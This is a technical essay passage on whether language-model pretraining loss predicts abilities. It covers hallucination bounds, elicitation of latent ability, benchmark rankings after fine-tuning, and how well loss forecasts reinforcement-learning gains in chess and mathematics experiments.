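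Smaller models beat larger ones on some tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) identifies 375 cases, a minority of its comparisons, in which the smaller of two open models that process both images and text did better on a subtask. Most of these subtasks involved spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception or some scientific subjects. When both models reasoned step by step, the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96 cases and fell behind in 101. Some of the leads would probably have shrunk or reversed in a retest without step-by-step reasoning, because the smaller model was ahead in some cases by luck. The two models may also differ in training data and design, so a gap need not come from scale.

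*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models made better forecasts by the Brier score but worse ones by CRPS, a score that takes into account all the values a forecast allows for. This decline in performance had not reversed even in the strongest models tested. The paper attributes it to overcommitment, meaning that the models put too much weight on one outcome. The finding depends heavily on how one measures a forecast's quality.

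### What a perfect predictor would get wrong

Step three of the scaling argument is about a predictor at the entropy floor, where most of the contest's failures would probably disappear. Someone who asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and then writes one will usually end it with "heavy", and a perfect predictor would expect that. Larger models seem to have learned the quotation before learning when to change its ending, which would explain why several of the curves turn upward.

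Misconceptions are hard to eliminate by lowering loss, because a perfect predictor would still predict that most writers repeat them. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that prompts encouraging GPT-3 to tell the truth made it more truthful but did not increase the share of answers that were both true and informative.

The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because it paid people to look for examples. The winning tasks are narrow, and changes in scale, prompting or post-training removed the inverse scaling on many of them. Gadre and colleagues found that, on average, models with lower loss still score better on ordinary benchmarks.

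A falling loss doesn't determine whether performance on a given task will improve. On Repetitive Algebra, which puts solved problems with misleading answers before a simple equation, accuracy rose with size in PaLM and fell in GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models, while loss fell in all four families. A developer has to test the task itself, and retest it as training continues.

### Falsehoods learned from true text

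The misconceptions in TruthfulQA come from false statements in the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a good predictor will make false statements even when its training text contains only true ones. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement about such a fact.

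Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and three about people who each appear only once. We can estimate the chance that the next statement is about someone new by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They don't for three of the ten, so the estimate is 30%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item is new. It is very rough for ten statements but accurate for millions.

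A model that predicts this text well must therefore give about 30% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no information about these dates, so it does best by treating all 365 as equally likely, for a loss of 5.90 nats on each. If it instead gave "I don't know" a probability of 99%, its loss would be 4.61 nats higher whenever the text stated a date, so minimizing the loss favors stating dates. About 30% of the birthday statements the model writes are then about people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those are wrong. It may still give the correct birthdays for the three people it saw once, since they serve only to estimate how many others it hasn't seen.

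Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare writing answers with judging them. A language model can act as a judge by accepting any answer to which it gives enough probability. They show that its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. For birthdays that never appeared in training, it can't judge better than a coin toss, so it errs almost every time it writes one. For arbitrary facts, this gives, with at least 99% probability,

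$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* the share of them whose question gets an answer only once, *W* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ the model's miscalibration. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million are about people who appear once. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

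$$0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta = 0.18 - \delta$$

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep this rate to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy that pretraining encourages. Here, δ looks only at answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W*. Suppose that the model gives those answers a total probability *m* and that they make up a share *t* of the text. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor *k*, and rescaling so that everything still sums to one, changes the loss to

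$$L(k) = L(1) - t\ln k + \ln(km + 1 - m)$$

The slope at *k* = 1 is *m* − *t*, and δ is its size. If δ isn't zero, adjusting *k* would lower the loss, so a model trained to a minimum should have a δ close to zero. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so.

### How far the theorem reaches

Lower loss should usually reduce these errors until they get close to the bound, so this is not inverse scaling. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is also perfectly calibrated, but it makes far more errors. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would make no such errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. More text helps only if the share of facts that appear once falls, and Kalai and Vempala note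 that in many collections this share stays about the same as the collection grows.

The theorem does not imply that a model will make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that the training text repeats often. Kalai and Vempala count the titles of published articles among these repeated facts, because most appear in several places, and suggest that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in their framework is anything that the source of the training text could contain, so a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination.

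In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the rate in some cases, even though it increased miscalibration and excess loss (KL divergence).

Post-training can do something similar, since it doesn't have to preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They partly blame benchmarks for the persistence of hallucination. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. They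 propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *c*, and deducting *c*/(1 − *c*) points for a wrong answer. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model was more than 90% sure.

Abstaining when unsure also means withholding some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To cut that to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. About 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

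## Ability a model has and ability it shows

A test score records what a model did with one particular prompt. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the prompt failed to bring out an ability the model has. Step five of the scaling argument depends on this difference, because it claims that people can draw out the skills that come with a low loss. The difference also affects the evidence on the other steps, since an ability that researchers measure badly will seem unrelated to the loss.

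Elicited ability is what a model does under the prompt or training that someone actually used. Latent ability is what it can do after some modest intervention, such as a better prompt or light fine-tuning. The intervention needs a stated limit, or budget. With enough training, almost any network can learn almost any task, even starting from random parameters, so an unlimited budget would make every ability latent in every model. If *B* is the set of interventions that the budget allows, then

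$$\text{latent ability}(B) = \max_{i \in B}\ \text{score after intervention } i$$

Enlarging the budget can only raise this number or leave it unchanged.

Two checks help distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching it. The first is to apply the same intervention to an untrained network. In the Othello experiment, an untrained network also learned to judge which player had more discs, though less well, so only the pretrained network's advantage came from pretraining. The second is to ask how much the intervention could have taught. As nost points out, nobody learns French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so a model that translates well after being given them must have learned French already.

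### Why a base model may hide ability

A good predictor has to anticipate writers' mistakes, and a small example shows how much ability this can hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the worksheets on the web come from careful pupils, who get 95% of answers right, and half from careless ones, who get 50% right. A prompt shows a worksheet with two right answers and two wrong ones. A careful pupil produces that sequence with probability 0.95² × 0.05² = 0.0023, and a careless one with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the pupil is almost certainly careless (96.5%). A perfect predictor therefore gives the right answer to the next question a probability of

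$$0.035 \times 0.95 + 0.965 \times 0.50 = 0.52$$

The same predictor would give the correct answer a probability of 92% if all four earlier answers had been correct. It can work out the answer in both cases, but giving it more than 52% after the worksheet with errors would raise its loss. On text like this, a low loss therefore requires a base model to show less ability than it has.

### Guessing the task and doing it

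A prompt tests two things at once, according to nost: whether the model can guess which task the prompt is about, and whether it can do that task. If a wrong guess always means a wrong answer, the score is a product:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{right task}) \times P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{right task})$$

A score underestimates a model's ability when the model sometimes fails to identify the task it is given. This can also exaggerate the effect of scale. If a small model identifies the task half the time and a large one 90% of the time, and both then answer correctly 80% of the time, they score 40% and 72%. A reader would probably conclude that the large model was better at the task itself.

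Experiments by janus on French-to-English translation, which nost summarises, illustrate the first factor. When GPT-3 failed to translate a sentence without solved examples, it often produced a blank line or another French sentence instead of attempting a translation. An average score can't distinguish a mix of good translations and total failures from translations that are all mediocre. Once the prompt made the task clear, more examples did not help.

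In a comment on nost's post, janus gave a simpler example. GPT-3 had to sort a list of five whole numbers.

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A description of the task in plain English | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| No examples, in the style of documentation for Python code | 76% |

A random ordering of five different numbers is right once in 120 attempts, so all three results are far above chance. The Python prompt beat the prompt with ten examples even though it contained no information about how to sort, so the gain can't have come from teaching the model to sort.

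It is less clear what GPT-3 had learned. Janus took the result to mean that it had learned the deeper pattern needed for sorting but could use it only with some prompts. In reply, nost suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting routine and was averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials that show short lists before and after sorting. On that view, the dependence on the prompt is evidence that the routine is missing. With a budget of three prompts, the latent ability on five-number lists is 76% under either reading, but only janus's gives much reason to expect success on longer lists.

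How much a model appears to know depends on the measure as well as the prompt. OpenAI had published a chart suggesting that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" whichever president the question asks for, and that knowing the order takes about 3 billion. When nost instead gave the GPT-2 models a running list of presidents with their dates, the smaller ones gave the next name a low probability but often had it among their ten most likely options. The test is weak because there have been only about 45 presidents, but it shows some knowledge that checking only the top answer would miss.

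### Five ways to score 50%

Even a well-designed test does not show why a model failed. A model can get half of a mathematics test wrong in at least five ways, according to nost.

1. Know how to solve half of the problems and not the rest.
2. Know how to solve them all, but get tired or distracted.
3. Know how to solve them all, but fail on a random half.
4. Know how to solve them all, but depend on the wording, so that "solve for X" fails where "find X" would have worked.
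5. Play the part of a student of unknown ability, so that one stray mistake leads to the same mistake throughout.

People mostly fail in the first two ways, and we interpret their scores with that in mind, but in nost's experience, language models constantly fail in the last three.

Different kinds of failure have different remedies. If a model scores 50% because it fails at random, five attempts at each problem give at least one right answer 97% of the time, though someone still has to pick it out. A model that lacks half of the methods stays at 50%. Rewording helps with the fourth kind, and a prompt full of correct work helps with the fifth. So a score of 50% can mean a latent ability anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%, even with only a few attempts per problem.

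### GPT-3 and BERT

The best-known early dispute over elicitation was about how GPT-3 compared with BERT, an older Google network that learned by filling in blanked-out words. The GPT-3 paper tested the model mostly by putting 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt. nost noted in 2021 that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as the larger version of BERT did after fine-tuning, although GPT-3 was 500 times bigger. The fine-tuned models usually saw more examples, but on some tests they saw only a few hundred.

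nost wrote that no amount of prompting could settle whether GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed or a 500-fold increase in size had improved it very little. They asked for tests that give a model a direct training signal about what the tester wants. In November 2021 they withdrew the claim that nobody knew which was true. A paper from that March had introduced P-tuning, which learns part of the prompt from data, and had used it to make GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on the same kind of test. That supports the view that handwritten prompts had understated what the GPT models could do. But nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the question about scale was still open at the time.

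### Fine-tuning every model before the test

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ran the kind of test nost had asked for, using 61 open models. The models came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and included both base and instruction-tuned models. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine.

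The researchers first tested every model as it was. Then they fine-tuned each one on practice questions from each benchmark and tested it on separate questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used the same setup for every model, with five passes over at most 50,000 practice questions and a choice of three learning rates. They trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed.

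To compare two rankings of the models, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. A τ of 0.5 means the rankings put three out of every four pairs in the same order.

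They also measured perplexity, in bits per byte, on encyclopedia pages, questions from a web forum and abstracts of scientific papers. All of this text dated from 2025, after every model in the study had been released.

| Rankings compared | τ, models tested directly | τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark and another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity on one kind of text and one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
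| Average perplexity and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a smaller intervention than fine-tuning, raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61.

The most useful result for the scaling argument is that base models' perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a τ of 0.78, meaning that 89% of pairs were in the same order. For instruction-trained models, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to instruction training, which tends to raise benchmark scores while worsening perplexity on ordinary text.

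Du and colleagues and Gadre and colleagues found close links between loss and scores among models that shared a training recipe. These 61 models had different recipes, and the link was much weaker when they were tested directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that models differ in how much material resembling each benchmark their training data happened to include, and that preparing the models equally removes this difference. This is a good explanation for part of what Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw when they changed the training text.

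The result is weaker for models of similar scale. Among models with published training details, pretraining compute differed by a factor of more than 5,000, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the agreement between benchmarks was 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after. Among the Yi models, which all used similar amounts of compute, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.30. Similar models also have similar scores, so chance can more easily change their order. These agreement figures don't include perplexity, but if benchmarks rank the same models differently, perplexity can't match all of their rankings.

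The choice of tasks also limits the finding. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write out an answer, and the researchers dropped five others on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 50,000 practice questions can also teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. The study doesn't separate these effects, so base-model loss may partly predict how quickly a model learns a task. That would still help step five, where a developer only needs the model to have the ability after modest preparation.

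### Facts that a model stores but does not state

Researchers can study latent ability most precisely with simple facts, because there is little to do except recall them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by collecting many candidate answers to a question and checking how often a method of scoring them puts a correct one above an incorrect one:

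$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" about 1%. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs (*K* = 0.375). A linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

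The full test put about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels to three instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output probabilities. Those methods included asking the model whether an answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

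This is good evidence that output probabilities understate what the network contains, but users can't get at much of that hidden knowledge. When Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among them, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't add it. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, for people as well as models.

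A larger budget does bring out some of these facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tests models on factual questions with written reasoning switched on and off, so the parameters are identical in both conditions. Its measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for *k* up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and sometimes nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the harder set. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts doesn't explain the gain.

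Researchers ran two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the reason. In one, they replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct after the repeated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (hard, varied facts) | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| EntityQuestions (facts in fixed templates) | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from being in reasoning mode. The text contains no information, so the extra tokens apparently help by giving the network room for more computation before it answers. Real reasoning helped more than the filler. In the other experiment, reasoning was off and the prompt included related facts that the model had written while reasoning, except any that gave away the answer. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. But when the model had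 invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be false.

The weaker models gained proportionally more from reasoning, partly because a given gain is a larger share of a low score. But this also means that testing without reasoning can make the stronger models look further ahead than they are, which would overstate how much ability improves when loss drops.

Elicitation doesn't always help, and the gains can be small. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a short cue to the prompt raised recall on two trivia question sets by 1.1% and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The same cue lowered accuracy on mathematics problems for three models. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning can improve access to stored facts.

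### What the loss measures about facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* explains why the loss should be a better guide to storage than to recall. It counts a fact as stored if a model can supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. Pretraining measures the loss in almost exactly this situation. For the fact to count as known, the model must also correctly answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which ask for it in reverse.

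The best models stored rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better, so a falling loss can be evidence of new knowledge even while scores on direct questions improve more slowly.

### Which gaps better elicitation closes

If models' abilities don't seem to match their losses, a fair test gives each model the same budget and checks whether the mismatch remains. Several of the known cases have been tested in roughly this way.

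| Apparent failure of loss to predict ability | What happened under closer testing | Mainly a failure of measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM models got worse with size on some contest tasks | One solved example in the prompt flattened the last four declines or turned them upward | Yes |
| Perplexity and benchmarks ranked models from different families differently | Equal fine-tuning raised τ from 0.48 to 0.74 | Largely |
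| Models memorised single biographies but could not answer questions about them | They still mostly failed after fine-tuning on similar questions | No |
| Gated convolutions matched attention on average loss but not on recall | The loss was higher on the recall tokens themselves, with no prompt involved | No |
| Weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 | The model with the lower loss did worse after fine-tuning | No |

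The biography models show that a modest budget can fail because the network has not stored the fact in a form it can use to answer questions. The weight decay result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their models differed in compute by a factor of thousands, while the two weight decay settings gave nearly the same loss.

A model may fail to reverse a fact because it never learned the reverse or because it has trouble producing it. For the invented facts in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so choosing among the model's likely answers could not have recovered it. On real facts, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer but no worse when they could pick it from a list. Those models seem to have the fact but have trouble recalling it.

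When a prompt fails to elicit an ability, that is weaker evidence about the model than when a prompt succeeds. A model that sorts 76% of lists correctly under one prompt can sort at least that many, but a model that fails under three prompts may succeed under a fourth. Before janus tried the Python prompt, the best available estimate of GPT-3's sorting ability was 50%.

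## Whether pretraining loss predicts the results of reinforcement learning

Prompting and light fine-tuning use few resources to draw out a model's latent ability. Developers of reasoning models devote far more to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. Step five of the scaling argument is much more secure if lower pretraining loss reliably leads to better results from RL.

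### Learning from checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use rewards that a program can compute. The model writes several solutions to a problem. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training then raises the probability of the successful solutions and lowers that of the others.

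GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

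RL therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. That is 57% when *p* is 10%, 8% when it is 1%, and 0.08% when it is 0.01%. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from.

### Coverage

Theorists call the probability that a base model assigns to good responses its coverage. Average loss measures coverage imperfectly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the training text always answers each problem with the same correct response, so the entropy floor is zero, and two models have the same average loss of 2 nats per response.

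| Model | Probability of the correct response | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 13.5% on every problem | 13.5% | 99% |
| Uneven | Nearly 100% on nine problems in ten, one in 485 million on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The uneven model does far better on the first attempt. But RL can improve the even model on every problem, while the uneven model will never earn a reward on the problems it fails.

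Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that separates these cases. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* in the training text, and π̂(*y*|*x*) the model's probability for it. The coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

with *y* drawn from the training text. It is the share of responses whose probability the model underrates by a factor of *N* or more, so lower is better. At *N* = 32 it is zero for the even model and 10% for the uneven one. Chen and colleagues prove that if someone draws about *N* responses from the model and keeps the best, the success rate falls short of the training text's own by roughly this share, up to a constant factor.

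The excess loss of a whole response, *D*, is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, which gives a bound:

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\ln N - 1}$$

*D* adds up over tokens, so even an excellent excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token solution. Guaranteeing a coverage profile of 10% would then require ln *N* to be 101, or about 10<sup>44</sup> attempts. For long solutions, a low loss per token therefore gives no practical guarantee about sampling.

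This is again a worst case, and Chen and colleagues prove that training on next-token prediction does better than that. Suppose the training sample happens to miss a kind of response that makes up one in 10,000. A model fitted exactly to the sample gives that kind a probability of zero, so its excess loss is infinite, but it underrates only one response in 10,000. In a reasoning task on artificial graphs, Chen and colleagues found that trained models' excess loss grew in proportion to response length, but their coverage profile stayed the same and sampling many responses still worked.

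Their evidence that loss is a weak guide comes from the same task. Loss fell throughout training, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse, and some saved models with lower loss were less likely to succeed than others with higher loss. Loss and coverage predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor with many.

I don't think this shows that pretraining loss is useless for forecasting. The comparison is among saved copies of models on one artificial task, and the theorem implies that next-token training tends to produce good coverage even where the loss measures it badly. The theory also assumes that the training text contains correct responses to the task reasonably often. Researchers can't compute the coverage profile for ordinary text because the true probabilities are unknown, so they use pass@k with a large *k* as a substitute.

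### The chess experiments

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the link between pretraining loss and RL results, using chess because small models can learn it, the training data is easy to control, and a program can check every move.

They converted human games from the website Lichess into tokens, four per move, and pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning, each of which listed possible continuations of a game, written as moves rather than words, and ended with the best one. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. The RL stage covered four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each at 8 to 11 levels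 of pretraining, for 36 combinations of size and pretraining level.

For each combination, they fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of the RL compute, *C*:

$$\text{score} = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - 20)$$

*L* is the pretraining loss on held-out games, *N* the number of parameters and *T* the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score after 10<sup>20</sup> operations of RL, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted form of *f* is

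$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

The table shows this curve, and a similar one for scores before RL, at three losses. Scores are the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10<sup>20</sup> operations of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 removes more than half of its excess over 0.41, the fitted floor for chess. According to the paper's fitted law for the loss, this reduction would take nearly 30 times the pretraining compute.

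Pretraining loss predicted the scores after RL very well. The rank correlation between the two went from −0.93 after 10<sup>16</sup> operations of RL to −0.99 after 10<sup>20</sup>. A curve relating loss to scores accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% after 10<sup>20</sup> operations. RL therefore made loss a better predictor of what the models could do, much as equal fine-tuning did for the 61 open models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

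The slope *g* depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale) and less on model size. At a loss of 0.50, ten times the RL compute adds about 4 percentage points. Ten times the pretraining tokens would raise that gain by 1.6 to 1.9 points. This part of the law is noisier, and it broke down on easy puzzles, where the strongest models were already close to their limit.

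To check the law, Shen and colleagues left out each run in turn and predicted its result from the others. The typical error was about 1 percentage point when they used the run's measured loss, and 2 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and training tokens. The error rose to 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model. This test better indicates how the law might perform on models larger than those they trained.

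They also used it to study how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With little compute, it was better to favor pretraining, because RL from a weak starting point gained little. The best share for RL then rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model.

These results extend Du and colleagues' finding to RL. Models that reached the same pretraining loss with different combinations of size and data also finished RL with nearly the same scores. But the recipe was fixed here too, and the pretraining text consisted entirely of chess games, so the loss measured little besides chess. On web text, a rare skill can improve without visibly changing the loss, which is the hardest problem for the scaling argument and one that chess avoids. Shen and colleagues add that their vocabulary had only 81 tokens and that chess reasoning,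 unlike reasoning in language, is not mixed up with knowledge of the world.

### The check on mathematics

To test whether the pattern holds for language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model of about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints from between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and ran RL on 24,900 mathematics problems. As before, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, the relation became tighter as RL compute grew, and the slope rose almost in line with the logarithm of the pretraining tokens.

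This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the copies came from one training run of a single model size, so lower loss always went with more training tokens, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The text was also unusually similar to the test.

### Models with different training text

Pretraining loss should predict the results of reinforcement learning less well when models are trained on different text, and several findings suggest that this is so. Han and colleagues found that changing a single pretraining setting can raise the loss and still improve the model after fine-tuning.

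*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, under the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at 30%. The paper examines four reasoning habits as a possible cause: checking one's work, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that lacked these habits improved less, and continued pretraining on text rich in them made the later gains much larger. Losses are not directly comparable between the two model families, so this result is more a case against judging a base model by its size than a test of whether loss predicts RL results.

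In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and then ran RL on competition-style problems. Increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters raised its scores both before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Keeping the size at 1 billion and mixing in another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning made that gain much larger.

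A developer who judged these options by loss on ordinary web pages would probably have chosen the larger model, since larger models reliably have lower loss. The finding also agrees with the chess law, in which the rate of improvement depended more on pretraining tokens than on parameters. However, Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving, so their results are final gains rather than rates of improvement.

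Ordinary benchmarks may be no better than loss at predicting the results of reinforcement learning (RL). *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 4 billion to a trillion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy on knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the tuned models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Most of this evidence concerns instruction tuning and open-ended answers, not RL on problems with a checkable solution.

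Another proposed test scores a base model by how often it gives the better of two responses a higher probability. A strong model writes both responses at similar length, one meeting every criterion for a good answer and the other breaking a few. This score had a correlation of more than 0.9 with performance after tuning. It also correctly predicted that a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters would overtake a Qwen2.5 one with 7 billion after RL. Like pretraining loss, the score is computed from the model's probabilities, but on text chosen to resemble the eventual task.

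### Predicting from sampled answers

A more direct way to predict the results of RL is to let the base model attempt the task many times. Bansal and colleagues compared each base model's pass@k on two mathematics tests with its pass@k after RL. The models that scored higher before RL generally scored higher after it. The comparison included the larger model and the one trained on extra mathematical text.

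Predicting the level a model reaches after RL is easier than predicting how much it gains, because if RL added the same amount to every model, those that started higher would still finish higher. Qu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that among copies of models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, higher accuracy could go with a worse result from RL. Pass@k at a large *k* and the loss on held-out examples were much better predictors.

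*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) separated, for each problem, how much a model improves from how well it performs. It covered 18 post-training runs, mostly RL runs released by other groups, on two starting models of 1.5 billion parameters each. Duan sampled each starting model up to 256 times per problem and kept the competition problems that the model solved at least once but in at most about a tenth of the samples.

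Even a perfect predictor can't predict the chance variation in a single run, so Duan first measured how predictable the gains were. Duan split the runs into two halves, measured how well the two halves' average gains matched, and used this to estimate the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. If this ceiling is *c*, a predictor with correlation ρ explains ρ²/*c*² of the predictable variance.

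| Predictor of the gain on a problem | Correlation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Correlation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's own success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability that it gives to a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The ceilings are high, which means that different runs on the same starting model improve largely the same problems. But the best predictors of improvement capture only 30% of the predictable variation for the first model (0.52²/0.95²) and 24% for the second. The best predictors of accuracy after training capture 54% and 58%.

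The second row is effectively the total loss on a correct solution, so that loss is some guide to whether RL will fix a problem, but not a good one. The first row understates how useful the success rate is as a predictor, because only rarely solved problems were kept and their success rates vary little.

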